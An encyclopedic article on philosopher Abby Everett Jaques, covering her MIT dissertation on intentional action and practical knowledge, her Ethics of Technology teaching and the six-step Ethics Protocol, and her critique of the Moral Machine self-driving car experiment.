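# Abby Everett Jaques: philosopher and teacher of technology ethics at MIT

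## Philosophical training and posts at MIT

Abby Everett Jaques is a philosopher who works on the nature of action and on the ethics and politics of technology. She trained in the first of these, studying what it is to do something on purpose. She received her PhD from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018 and stayed on as a postdoctoral associate. Engineering teachers know her for the technology ethics class she created at MIT and for the Ethics Protocol, a six-step method for making design decisions responsibly. She wrote the protocol's content with the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown. She also wrote a 2019 paper attacking the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the MIT Media Lab that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

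### Degree and posts

Jaques earned her doctorate in philosophy at MIT, where Kieran Setiya supervised her dissertation. MIT's list of philosophy dissertations dates it to September 2018. Two biographical notes from her years as a postdoctoral researcher are available online, but neither mentions any education before MIT.

The fuller account of Jaques's posts is the note on the University of Miami's *Presenters* page for We Robot 2019, part of an annual conference on the law and policy of robotics. The university put the page up on 15 March 2019 and last changed it on 8 April, so the note is good evidence only for that spring. Jaques was then a postdoctoral associate in MIT's philosophy department, where she mainly taught bioethics and the ethics of technology. She was also Ethics of AI Project Lead at the MIT Quest for Intelligence and Research Fellow in Digital Ethics at the Jain Family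 Institute, a New York think tank, and she helped to organize Computational Cultures, another MIT initiative. The note has no starting dates, but the Quest role cannot have begun before 2018, when MIT launched the Quest as a campus-wide effort to understand natural intelligence by combining science with engineering.

On 31 May 2019, a few weeks after the last change to that page, a photo caption in *Solving The Tech Industry's Ethics Problem Could Start In The Classroom*, from the radio station Connecticut Public, called Jaques a "philosophy professor". MIT's records suggest otherwise. *Placement etc*, MIT's table of jobs taken by its philosophy graduates, omits names, but only one of the four rows for 2018 lists the field as "ethics and politics of technology", and the conference note describes Jaques's research in nearly the same words. The first job in that row is a postdoc at MIT, without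 the "TT" that the department uses to mark every regular tenure-track job in the table. The journalist probably used "professor" loosely, as journalists often do for anyone who teaches at a university.

After MIT she went to Stanford. Stanford University's *Abby Jaques / Political Theory Workshop*, an undated talk announcement, lists her as holding an interdisciplinary ethics fellowship in partnership with Apple University, Apple's internal training arm. This is her last documented post. She probably started around 2020, because an older version of MIT's placement table, which ends with the graduates of 2019, already lists her postdoc at "Apple/Stanford University". The newer version runs to 2025 and still gives that postdoc as her current job. Fellowships of this kind seldom last five years, so the entry is probably out of date, and her present position is unknown.

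MIT's programme on the Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC) has published teaching content by Jaques, but neither biographical note lists a post for her there.

### The dissertation

In *Knowing and doing, well and good*, Jaques (2018) asks how acting intentionally relates to knowing something. Over four chapters and 177 pages, she argues that the answer matters beyond the philosophy of action because it bears on what knowledge is, how oppression works and what grounds ethics.

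The first chapter sets out the view that the other three rely on. A man making tea fills the kettle intentionally, but he also hums, wakes the cat and jerks his hand back from the steam without intending to. For Jaques, an aim of control distinguishes filling the kettle from the rest. She then argues that this control is practical knowledge, a notion she takes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. It is the special knowledge that people can have of what they are doing, how and why. The man can say, without watching his hands to work it out, that he is filling the kettle by holding it under the tap because he wants tea.

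Anscombe's best-known example, from her book *Intention* (1957), helps explain why control might be equated with a kind of knowledge. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the man buys margarine when his list has butter, the mistake is in what he did, and he corrects it by going back to the shop. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list because the action has to match it, so a person who knows in this way what she is doing is not merely observing her own movements.

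Philosophers disagree about how closely action and knowledge are linked. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, set out the strong version: necessarily, an agent who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it. The standard counterexample comes from Donald Davidson. A man presses hard on his pen, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies, but doubts that it is working. If all ten come out, he seems to have made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. Jaques's talk of an aim leaves room for this case, since people can miss what they aim at. The man may be aiming at control, and so at practical knowledge, but fall short of it by the tenth sheet. However, if the aim alone is enough to make an action intentional, Jaques still has to explain why people who act on purpose so reliably know what they are doing.

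In the second chapter Jaques applies the view to a debate about knowledge in general. Suppose two travellers read on the same timetable that the last train leaves at 11:40. One would just like to sleep at home, and the other has surgery at seven the next morning. We may be inclined to say that the first knows when the train leaves and that the second had better check. Some philosophers accept this and hold that what you know depends partly on practical factors such as what is at stake for you, so the second traveller lacks knowledge that the first has, even though their evidence is the same. Jaques calls them "shifty epistemologists". They usually argue from the principle that if you know something, you may act on it. The second traveller may not act on the timetable without checking, so they conclude that she does not know when the train leaves.

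Jaques also ties knowledge to action, so she has to explain why her account does not lead to the shifty view. Her account concerns an agent's knowledge of her own action, whereas the shifty argument is about outside facts that the agent relies on, such as a departure time. Jaques argues that her account undermines the motivation for the shifty view, which removes a reason to believe the view but does not show that it is false. She adds, more cautiously, that her account may debunk the view by explaining why people would find it attractive even if it were false.

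On one reconstruction of the debunking, the second traveller checks the departure board because she wants to be in control of getting home, and a slip would have serious consequences for her. Her checking is then a sign of how much control she needs, not of ignorance about the time. A defender of the shifty view can answer that it still sounds wrong to say "I know it leaves at 11:40, but I had better make sure", and the need for control does not obviously explain that away. Jaques's caution about the stronger claim looks justified.

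The third chapter, the political one, is about epistemic injustice, which means being wronged as a knower. Miranda Fricker, who popularized the term in 2007, described two forms of it. A prejudiced hearer may believe a speaker less than she deserves, or a whole society may lack the concepts someone needs to understand what is happening to her, as women did before "sexual harassment" had a name. Jaques proposes a new account of epistemic injustice and combines it with her first chapter. If every intentional action aims at practical knowledge, then an injustice that damages people's knowledge can also damage their ability to act. Marginalized people therefore face a dilemma that she calls shackling.

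An example might be a junior engineer, the only woman on her team, who spots an error in a colleague's figures and wants to correct it. Her colleagues are apt to hear a complaint or an attack, and what she does by speaking up depends partly on how they take it. She can speak and lose control over what she is doing, or she can turn the correction into something they will recognise, such as a joke or a timid question, and give up what she meant to do. Jaques holds that shackling both manifests and constitutes oppression, meaning that it is both a symptom of the engineer's position and part of what it is to be in that position.

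The idea resembles the "double bind" that Marilyn Frye described in the 1980s, in which every option open to a person brings some penalty. Shackling adds a different kind of loss, because it cuts the engineer off from something that acting itself aims at, even if nobody punishes her. How much this adds depends on the argument of the first chapter. A reader who thinks that people can act perfectly well with a hazy idea of what they are doing will agree that her colleagues treat her unfairly, but doubt that they have damaged her agency.

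Jaques's last chapter is about practical reason, the standards for deciding well or badly what to do. She argues that her view of action leads to a new kind of constitutivism, the position that those standards follow from what action is. The usual example is chess. A chess player is trying to give checkmate, so giving away a queen for nothing is a bad move by a standard the player accepted by choosing to play. People can avoid that standard by not playing chess, but they can hardly avoid acting, so a standard that follows from what action is would apply to everyone.

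Ally's doctoral thesis, *Action, Reason and Will*, examines the two most prominent earlier attempts to do this. David Velleman treats agency as a special way of knowing and intention as an attitude that embodies self-knowledge, so his view is the closest to Jaques's. Christine Korsgaard holds that people make themselves into agents by choosing in accordance with the moral law. Ally argues against Korsgaard that the moral law doesn't follow logically from the mere fact that people are free to deliberate.

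Jaques raises a related difficulty against her own position. A burglar who has studied the house, picks the lock cleanly and leaves with the silver knows exactly what he is doing, how and why. Measured by practical knowledge alone, he has acted well. If the nature of action yields no other standard, it is hard to see where his reason not to steal comes from. Jaques accepts that her constitutivism threatens the existence of moral reasons, their generality, or both. They might hold only for certain people, such as those whose plans happen to depend on the goodwill of others. She suggests some possible ways out, but the problem is a serious one for any theory that measures action by how well the agent understands it. Her supervisor, Setiya, had reason to press the point, since he had argued in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007) that the nature of agency cannot supply the standards of practical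 reason.

### From action to technology

Jaques's abstract for her dissertation does not mention technology, but she was already working on the subject in the year she finished. In 2018, according to MIT News, she, Jim Magarian and other colleagues began piloting a way of teaching ethics to engineers as a set of skills. The month isn't given, so the pilot may have started before she completed the thesis, and nothing shows that she left one subject before taking up the other. At least one other person in her department was working on technology too, since MIT's list for September 2018 also includes David Gray's *Ethics for Artificial Agents*.

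In October 2018 MIT announced the Schwarzman College of Computing, which was meant to connect computing with the other disciplines on campus. At a celebration of its founding, the chair of the faculty, Susan Silbey, promised that the College would educate "a different kind of technologist", MIT News reported. The same collection of pieces contains a proposal that moral philosophers should both teach in the College and advise its project teams. It includes a caution that discussing the risks of technology purely as ethics suggests that individuals can and should solve them, when many of the problems call for systemic change. MIT's *Computing and AI* contains another proposal, for an Ethics Lab within the College.

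SERC became the College's home for this work, supporting teaching and research on the effects of computing. According to MIT, the Quest for Intelligence, where Jaques had been leading the project on the ethics of AI, joined the College as a research arm in January 2020. Jobs like hers have since become regular in the philosophy department. Two later graduates in MIT's placement table, from 2019 and 2021, also took postdocs at MIT and have the ethics of technology among their fields. PhilJobs' *Postdoctoral Associate* advertises a post starting in July 2026 for a philosopher of computing and technology who will teach two courses a year and share duties with SERC.

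The University of Miami note gives a half-joking motive for Jaques's turn towards technology, the hope of helping society work out what to do about AI before AI decides. She has not cited the new College as a reason. The Stanford University announcement repeats the joke and also mentions her method. By then, Jaques was extending her dissertation's theory of intentional action to artificial agents and to how dealing with them affects people's own agency.

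## Teaching engineers to reason about ethics

In spring 2019 Jaques taught Ethics of Technology, an undergraduate class she had created to help future engineers and computer scientists see what can go wrong with the things they make. MIT Philosophy's *Course History* lists her as the class's only teacher that term. In the same academic year she taught bioethics with Robin Scheffler and co-taught an evening seminar on ethics in everyday life.

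### An unseen bag of treats

A May 2019 story by the Boston radio station WBUR described one of the sessions. Jaques put a large paper bag at the front of the room and told her 30 students only that it held treats. They had to work out how best to share them. One student suggested emptying the bag first, and another wanted to put somebody in charge. After about a dozen ideas, the class voted to give every student a random number that would determine their pick once the bag was open. Jaques then tipped out baked goods, including rice crispy treats and chocolate chip cookies, and a student asked who in the room was vegan. "Our system didn't protect a certain important minority," Jaques said, and the class had to try to add some protection afterwards.

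A lottery is an attractive way to share things out because it favours nobody. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "pure procedural justice" for cases, such as a fair bet, in which any result counts as fair as long as everyone followed a fair procedure. Sharing food is different because people also need to end up with something they can eat. Suppose one student is vegan, only one of 30 treats is vegan, and the other students pick at random. The vegan student is as likely as anyone to go first, but she has only about an even chance of getting something she can eat, while everyone else is sure to get something they can eat.

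The students lacked information about each other as well as about what was in the closed bag, and they could have asked about diets before they voted. The vote was no safeguard, since a majority can easily overlook a need it doesn't share. Cel Skeggs, a computer science student in the class, had spent the term asking how each technology affected LGBTQ people, and found that classmates who proposed solutions had sometimes not considered the question. Uber made a similar mistake when it required drivers to verify their identity with a selfie. The check failed to recognise some transgender drivers, who lost access to the app.

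Jaques's worries about AI included privacy, especially facial recognition "tracking us continuously and pervasively". Better engineering could make this problem worse. A system that recognised every face correctly would not lock Uber drivers out of the app, but it would also be much better at tracking people.

Some technology companies had hired ethicists to spot such problems. Jaques thought that this was not enough and that engineers had to understand the pitfalls themselves. The treats example suggests one reason, since an ethicist who arrived after the vote could only have patched a scheme that had already left people out.

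Other philosophers soon took over the class. Milo Phillips-Brown and Q. White taught it in autumn 2019, and Kevin Mills taught it in autumn 2021 and spring 2023. It is unclear who taught it in 2024 and 2025, if anyone did. Michal Masny was teaching it in spring 2026, according to *A philosophy of work* (Daniel, 2026), and was due to leave for the University of Colorado at Boulder that autumn. The class isn't in MIT Philosophy's *Fall 2026 Course Schedule*, but it may not have ended, because MIT's catalogue lists it as a spring class.

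### Ethics as a skill

Jaques also helped bring ethics into engineering courses. In 2018 she began a pilot with Phillips-Brown, Marion Boulicault and Jim Magarian as part of New Engineering Education Transformation (NEET), a School of Engineering programme in which students spend a year building something, such as an autonomous drone or a biological chip that simulates the human gut. In a workshop during class, the team gave students a step-by-step guide to recognising and thinking through the ethical and political sides of their own project.

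Boulicault and Phillips-Brown argue for this approach in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, in which Jaques did not take part. The ethics section of an engineering textbook, if there is one, usually offers historical case studies, such as the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and summaries of moral theories, such as John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism or Immanuel Kant's account of why one should follow rules. Boulicault and Phillips-Brown object that this material is too far from what engineers do when they make things. Students told them they felt alienated from the case studies and didn't always see how these related to their own work. It is often unclear how to apply the theories, and most of the people who wrote them weren't thinking about technological change.

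They would rather teach ethics as a set of skills, or what Aristotle called *techne*. Students could then use those skills to make routine decisions in the lab, and to decide whether to accept industry funding and whether anyone should make a given technology.

Doore, Trim and colleagues share some of these doubts in *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (2025). They think case studies can widen students' sense of what is possible, but find it unclear how well case studies alone teach students to notice when they are about to make a decision with ethical implications. The Challenger disaster is poor practice for this because students know from the start that something went wrong, while an engineer choosing a default setting gets no such warning.

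The objection to moral theory seems weaker the more students need to settle conflicts as well as notice them. A student may see that her design trades privacy against safety and still have to decide which matters more, and Mill and Kant have a good deal to say about that. Boulicault and Phillips-Brown don't want to abandon theory, though. They want humanities classes alongside the skills teaching, and they mention Ethics of Technology, where students read an article about surveillance in China and Michel Foucault's writing on the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Mills's later version was also a fairly traditional philosophy class. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics of Technology* (2023), written work made up 75% of the grade.

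Jaques and Phillips-Brown also taught a January workshop on ethical engineering with Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine. The Jain Family Institute's undated announcement, *Workshop in Ethical Engineering*, describes students applying a protocol to an engineering project. According to MIT's *Course 24* catalogue, which still lists the workshop, students may instead develop their own protocol for the final project.

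### The Ethics Protocol

The fullest public account of the Ethics Protocol comes from a lecture that Serena Booth, a PhD student at MIT, gave in autumn 2020 to Software Studio, a course on designing and building software. Phillips-Brown and Jaques supplied the content. The slides, *Ethics Protocol* (Booth, Phillips-Brown and Jaques, 2020), begin with a scenario in which students work for the petition site Change.org. Users are leaving because they have learned that the company is for-profit and never officially presents their petitions to the government. A manager asks the students to build a version that looks and feels exactly like a real government petition page. They choose among seven responses, from doing it happily to resigning and leaking information to the public. *Ethics Protocol* argues that it is better for students to think about their values now, in a classroom, than later under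 pressure from an employer.

The protocol has six steps: envision possible futures, identify stakeholders, identify the values at play, identify value-laden design choices, choose and justify, and build. Booth worked through them using the example of a contact-tracing app, which notifies people who have been near someone with COVID-19.

Envisioning futures means imagining what the world might be like once the product is in use. In the lecture's optimistic example, the country has no cases within two months, schools reopen, and the government voluntarily stops collecting data. Students then had five minutes to add their own futures. Some imagined a government using the app to track protesters, or hackers using it for blackmail. Others thought users might become overconfident, take more risks and get tested less often, so the app could do harm even if nobody abused it.

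In the next step, a stakeholder is anyone or anything that can affect the project or be affected by it. This is much broader than the usual definition in software design, which covers the people who make a product or are likely to use it. In the MIT OpenCourseWare podcast *Making Ethical Decisions in Software Design*, Booth gives the example of Uber. A designer would ordinarily think of drivers and passengers, but the protocol also includes the traditional taxi drivers whom the app undercuts. Economists call costs that fall on outsiders externalities, but according to the slides, "there are no ethical externalities". Designers are not responsible for everything, according to the same slides, but they need to know what all the ethical elements are. Subgroups matter too. For the tracing app, students listed homeless people, essential workers, people with poor phone reception and, with a question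 mark, the coronavirus.

To identify the values at play, students look at the effects on these stakeholders through three lenses:

- The outcome lens is for asking in what ways the product makes things better or worse for stakeholders.
- The process lens is for asking how the process treats them, including whether they consent, take part and can see what is going on.
- The structure lens is for asking how the outcomes, and the differences in treatment, fall across different stakeholders. Booth suggests that "justice lens" might be a more descriptive name.

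The lenses can lead to different judgments of the same case, as they do with the bag of treats. Most students got something they could eat, so the outcome was good on the whole, and the process gave everyone a vote and an equal chance of a good number. Only the structure lens shows that the losses all fell on people with particular diets. Jaques's argument about self-driving cars involves a similar concern with who bears the losses. The slides then include questions for students about what is missing from the lenses and what their own values are, so the set is open to additions.

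The fourth step connects these values to particular design choices. Students can work forward from a decision they know they will face, such as whether the app should use GPS or Bluetooth, and trace its consequences. They can also work backward from an imagined future. For example, if the app fails because it raises too many false alarms, one cause might be the way it gets information about positive cases.

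### Three ways to confirm a case

Booth's main example was that last decision. The lecture compares three ways for the app to find out who has COVID-19.

| How the app confirms a case | Values promoted | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Users report their status without proof | Structure: users don't have to see a doctor. Process: everything is transparent | Outcome: bad actors can prank the system |
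| Users report their status with a doctor's note | Outcome: fewest false positives | Structure: high barrier to use. Process: less privacy |
| The app monitors users' vocal patterns | Outcome: finds the most cases | Process: users have not consented to the data collection. Structure: the model uses only English data |

Students using the slides have to say for whom each value goes up or down. Reporting without proof helps people who can't afford a doctor or don't feel safe seeing one, but it harms people whom a false report sends into needless isolation. Requiring a doctor's note protects people from false reports, but it shuts out those whom the first option helped and ties each patient to a specific medical visit. Voice monitoring would mainly help people whose infections would otherwise go unnoticed and those they might infect, and it would harm everyone whose voice the app analyses without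 consent.

The app could monitor the speech of people who don't speak English and still miss their infections. This also casts doubt on the claimed benefit. A model trained on English might find the most cases among English speakers and do badly in a neighbourhood where most people speak Spanish, so any judgment of the outcome has to consider who benefits.

In the fifth step the designer picks an option and defends it. In the lecture's example, the designer chooses to have users report a case with an authorisation code from their doctor. The code keeps bad actors from forcing people to isolate, and users consent to reporting, as they would not to voice monitoring. The justification also includes the drawbacks, which are that fewer people will report and that privacy suffers.

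Ethical decisions continue in the last stage, building. According to the slides, "minor" technical decisions can have ethical consequences, and one question for students is whether notifications should be immediate. An immediate alert gives people more time to protect others, but someone who has seen only one colleague that day might guess who is ill. The final slide has a reminder to ask "Should I build this?" That question comes late, because a team that has already compared ways of confirming cases has more or less assumed that it will build the app.

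### What the method leaves open

The protocol contains no rule for weighing one value against another. If every entry in the table counted equally, reporting without proof would rank first, with two values promoted and one demoted. But the lecture's choice is the doctor's code, which has one promoted and two demoted. That may well be the right choice, but it depends on judging that preventing false alarms matters more than making the app easy for everyone to use. A team working where few people have a doctor could fill in the same table and reasonably choose reporting without proof.

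In their list of goals, Booth and colleagues say the protocol is for assessing priorities and compromising, not for searching for a simple "right" answer. They also warn against using it to justify decisions already made. Daniel Jackson, the computer scientist who taught Software Studio with Booth, says in the podcast that the course never treats one ethical evaluation as correct and another as incorrect. He still thinks teachers can judge whether an analysis is competent, for example by how far-reaching and balanced it is. So a student could do well with a thorough analysis that ends in a choice most people would find appalling.

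A later version, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethical Protocol Assignment* (2025) from the summer course Experiential Ethics, partly addresses this problem. It leaves out the building step, asks for at least ten stakeholders, and asks students how they might justify their choice to the people it makes worst off. This resembles T. M. Scanlon's view that right and wrong depend on what we could justify to each person affected. For the tracing app, the designer would have to justify the choice to someone who is ill but can't warn anyone because she has no doctor. There may be no good justification to give her, which is a reason to look for another design, such as letting free testing sites issue codes.

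Even then, the designer only imagines the conversation. According to the slides, the protocol does not replace participatory design, in which people who will use a product or live with its effects help design it. A list of stakeholders is limited by what its writer knows. Jaques's class learned about its mistake because a student spoke up, and a designer working alone might never have thought of vegans.

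The protocol helps most when the designer has the power to choose. The Change.org engineer could use it to explain what is wrong with the fake government page, but that would not stop the manager from giving the job to someone else.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics Protocol* (2026) nevertheless makes the lecture available as editable files in SERC's open collection, so teachers elsewhere can adapt it.

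### Evidence of effects

Most of the evidence closest to Jaques's work is about what students think of the teaching. Gibert and Boulicault (2021), in *Experiential Ethics 2021*, surveyed 28 students from an earlier year of the summer course, and 22 replied. They rated their satisfaction with the course at an average of 8.4 out of 10, and 96% would recommend it. 86% said their knowledge of ethics and ability to engage with it had increased, and 82% agreed they had been able to apply skills from the class to their final project.

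These are good results for a course evaluation, but they are weak evidence about conduct. The students had chosen an ethics course, there was no comparison group, and people are not reliable judges of their own ethical skill. The survey also did not measure what anyone went on to build. Despite their praise, only 46% of the students saw themselves taking another ethics class.

Srinivas Kaza, a computer science student in Jaques's class, told WBUR that learning about ethics had eliminated "a lot of choices" of employer. His remark is the nearest thing to evidence that her class changed students' conduct, but it is one student's account, given before a job offer had tested his decision. In Software Studio, Booth saw students take part seriously and begin to integrate ethics into their thinking, partly, she thought, because it counted towards their grade. She also worried that the course was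 still "building in a sandbox", because student software rarely reaches the public.

Research on responsible-computing courses more generally is cautiously encouraging. Doore and colleagues prefer ethics lessons that build on a course's technical material to self-contained ones, citing "growing evidence" that integration may benefit students in the short and longer term. They report that students often fail to see the relevance of a stand-alone ethics course when it is their only exposure to the subject. They recommend that departments offer both kinds of teaching, as MIT has done with Ethics of Technology and the lecture in Software Studio. But the benefit could be greater interest or confidence, which doesn't guarantee that students will act differently at work.

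Experiments that look at decisions give mixed results. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave software developers and students a series of workplace dilemmas. Telling them to consider the code of the ACM, a leading professional body for computing, had no observable effect on their answers. This is only weak evidence against the protocol, because reading a code is a much lighter intervention than practising with the protocol for a term.

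In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned students in large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then examined campus restaurant receipts. Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the other group's share stayed at 52%. So ethics teaching can change what people do, at least when the choice is easy and entirely their own, but an engineer who objects to a feature may have to argue with a manager or miss a deadline. A comparable test of the Ethics Protocol would train only some project teams and then compare the software they build.

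## The argument against the Moral Machine

Through the Moral Machine, an online game, millions of people had given their opinion on whom a self-driving car should be designed to spare. In 2019 Jaques argued that the game poses the wrong question, so even thoughtful players can end up recommending bad rules.

### The trolley problem and the experiment

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed it. In the version LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) give, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot move. You can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it would kill one person. Most people say they would pull the switch. In a companion case, you are on a footbridge, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy stranger into its path. Most people say they would not, although one person would again die in place of five. Philosophers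 use the two cases to look for a principle that explains the difference. Foot was writing about abortion, and trolley cases are useful partly because people have fewer settled feelings about them.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) adapts the trolley problem to self-driving cars. In one scenario, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Users click on the outcome they prefer in each of 13 scenarios.

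The game went online in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The researchers varied nine factors: species (humans or pets), the number of lives, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the people at risk were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

Users most strongly favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When they had to choose between young and old, they spared the young about three times in four, 49 percentage points more often than the old. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of "Eastern" countries that includes Japan and Indonesia, and people in more unequal countries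 more strongly favoured high-status characters over low-status ones.

Jaques's summary of the experiment is slightly inaccurate. She lists doctors, businesspeople, homeless people and criminals as its measure of "social value" and treats pregnancy as a further variable. But Awad and colleagues did not link doctors, criminals or pregnant women to any of the nine factors, and included them mostly to make the game less repetitive. They did report how each character fared, and criminals ranked below dogs. Jaques also mentions the preference for the fit and wealthy alongside the preference for saving lives, without noting that the first was weaker.

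The clash with expert opinion that she stresses is only partial, too. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which in 2017 had issued the only official guidelines so far, also put human life above animal life. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age.

Participants at the We Robot conference in Miami discussed Jaques's paper, *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster*, on 13 April 2019. Authors do not present their own work there, according to We Robot's *Program* (2018), so Jason Millar of the University of Ottawa led the session. The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

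### Votes, social value and bias

Jaques begins by agreeing with objections that others had already made. Engineers complain that the Moral Machine's dilemmas are extremely rare, and that dwelling on them may frighten people away from cars that would make the roads safer. She also agrees that counting people's preferences does not settle what they should prefer, which is one reason the US Constitution protects minorities from majorities.

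Jaques next rejects the idea that a car should favour people of greater value to society. She argues that categories such as "doctor" and "criminal" don't track anything moral. Larry Nassar was a doctor who molested hundreds of young gymnasts, and "criminal" covers both a neo-Nazi mass shooter and someone convicted of using marijuana. No one could calculate a person's real social value either, because it would include every later effect of that person's life. In an example she adapts from the philosopher James Lenman, a kind young doctor saves many patients, one of whom becomes a new Hitler. A car could not see any of this anyway, since some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some serial killers wear Savile Row suits.

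The argument from unknowable effects proves too much. If our ignorance of the distant future stops us from judging people by their effects, it also seems to stop us from judging rules by theirs, as Jaques goes on to do. She could reply that only foreseeable effects count, but a defender of social value can say the same about doctors. Her points about crude categories and about what a car can detect are stronger, though they work best against status and occupation. A car can count people and can often tell a child from an adult, so at this stage her arguments don't rule out saving more lives or saving the young.

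Jaques argues that the forced choice makes things worse. A user who has to pick between a large woman and a fit man will either choose arbitrarily or fall back on prejudice, and showing people's fitness suggests that it matters. Jaques overstates how little users had to go on. The scenarios also varied who was crossing legally, who was in the car and whether it had to swerve, so someone who thought fitness irrelevant could decide on those grounds. But nobody could answer that the car should choose at random, or that the street needed a better crossing.

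### From single crashes to rules

Jaques thinks the game would still mislead people if its designers removed fitness, wealth and everything else that is plainly irrelevant, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A driver who swerves makes a single choice, but a car maker's code applies the same rule in every car that runs it, so we have to ask what pattern of advantage and disadvantage the rule would create.

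She calls the mistake methodological individualism, treating a social matter as only a collection of individual choices. Her alternative, the structural approach, is to judge a rule by the world that results when it applies everywhere. The same concern appears in her dissertation's account of oppression and in the structure lens of the Ethics Protocol.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people would spare a child over an elderly person, and 1,000 drivers face that choice. If each driver follows their own judgment, about 600 elderly people and 400 children die. If a manufacturer turns the majority view into a rule, all 1,000 people who die are elderly, even though nobody has changed their mind. Someone who reads "60%" in a survey could easily miss this effect. It doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, and anyone who thinks children should always come first will welcome it.

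Jaques takes the moral part of her argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who points out that a series of transactions can start from a fair position, and each be fair, but still end in disaster. For example, if every employer hires through friends, each hire may wrong no one, but people without connections may never find work. Anderson concludes that we need standards for whole systems of rules as well as for each transaction.

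Jaques takes from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) the point that facts about individuals often depend on one another, so adding them up leaves something out. If a teacher grades on a curve and gives only one A, Mary's excellent essay explains why she got it and her classmates didn't, but not why there was only one. Jaques concludes that individualism is never the right approach to social phenomena. She hardly needs such a broad claim. Garfinkel is concerned with explaining society, and Anderson's point is enough to show that a rule can be bad even when each use of it looks acceptable.

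### The car park, the pavement and the crossing

Jaques asks us to imagine a supermarket car park where the rule is that cars hit an elderly person to avoid a baby in a pushchair, a choice that may seem right in a single crash. Children could run about safely because cars would swerve into old people to avoid them. The elderly would lose access to public space, though they have as much right as anyone to go shopping.

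A rule of swerving onto the pavement to avoid people in the road has a similar flaw. It would make pavements dangerous, so everyone would have a reason to walk in the road. If we then protected pedestrians only when they cross legally, that would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking, a trivial offence. In places like Manhattan, people who never jaywalked might never get across the street.

Jaques then asks how to make sure that cars can stop, instead of looking for a better rule about whom to hit. Cities can provide enough crossings in the right places, put up guardrails so that people don't cross elsewhere, and keep sightlines clear. For the crashes that remain, she suggests the right rule may involve chance, since it seems unfair to legislate winners and losers in cases that depend so much on luck. In the illustration above, deciding by coin toss would kill about 500 people on each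 side.

These proposals are sensible, although guardrails seem inconsistent with her concern for pedestrians. They too create a pattern of disadvantage, because they make people on foot walk further so that cars can keep moving.

Jaques doesn't apply her test to the preference for saving more lives, which was among the strongest in the survey. That preference might well pass. People seldom know in advance whether they will be in the larger group or the smaller one, so a rule of saving the larger group lowers the risk for nearly everyone, and it doesn't single out anyone by age or wealth. If it does pass, the public got at least one important answer right, and Jaques goes too far in claiming that the Moral Machine guarantees wrong answers.

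### Rare crashes and equal standing

The car park example also conflicts with a point Jaques has already accepted, that unavoidable crashes are extremely rare. If they are, elderly shoppers have little to fear from a rule that applies only in such crashes, and no sensible pedestrian would leave the pavement because of it. The rule would change how people live only if such crashes happened constantly.

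Ordinary driving is a better example. Awad and colleagues note that harm is more often possible than inevitable, and that cars must then divide the risk among road users. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* likewise describes self-driving cars as making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. A car passing between a lorry and a cyclist has to set its distance from each, and it makes similar adjustments on every trip. If cars left old people slightly less room than others, nobody would notice on a single journey, but over millions of journeys more old people would die.

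Jaques could also argue from equal standing, without relying on the predictions. A law that gave the rich first claim on lifeboats would be insulting even if no ship ever sank, because the state would have declared that some lives matter less. Jaques treats the moral equality of persons as a minimum requirement of moral and political theory, so she could make this argument however rare the crashes are. Awad and colleagues defend their own project in a similar way, arguing that society needs to agree beforehand how to resolve these cases "regardless of how rare" they are.

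I think the argument holds in this form, but it is stronger for wealth than for age. Old people were once young, so a rule that favours the young could treat everyone equally over a whole life, except those who are already old when it begins, who would face the added risk without having had the benefit. To reject such a rule, Jaques would have to argue that people have a claim to equal protection at every age, and she doesn't. The argument also depends less on structure than she would like, since a single driver who decided to aim for the poor would show the same contempt. A rule in every car is worse mainly because it makes the contempt official and leaves people no way to avoid it.

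### What the data are for

Awad and colleagues argue for collecting public preferences because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find unacceptable. A government that gives children no special status, for instance, should be ready to explain why when a car sacrifices a child. But the researchers do not tell car makers simply to follow the majority, or claim that public preferences should necessarily decide policy. They also point out that their sample was self-selected, and they warn policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences".

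Jaques describes the Moral Machine as crowdsourcing guidelines for programming cars. This goes further than its researchers do in *Nature*, but she has some reason to say it. They call the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics. LaCroix (2022) also points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that three of the researchers helped to propose a voting-based system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas.

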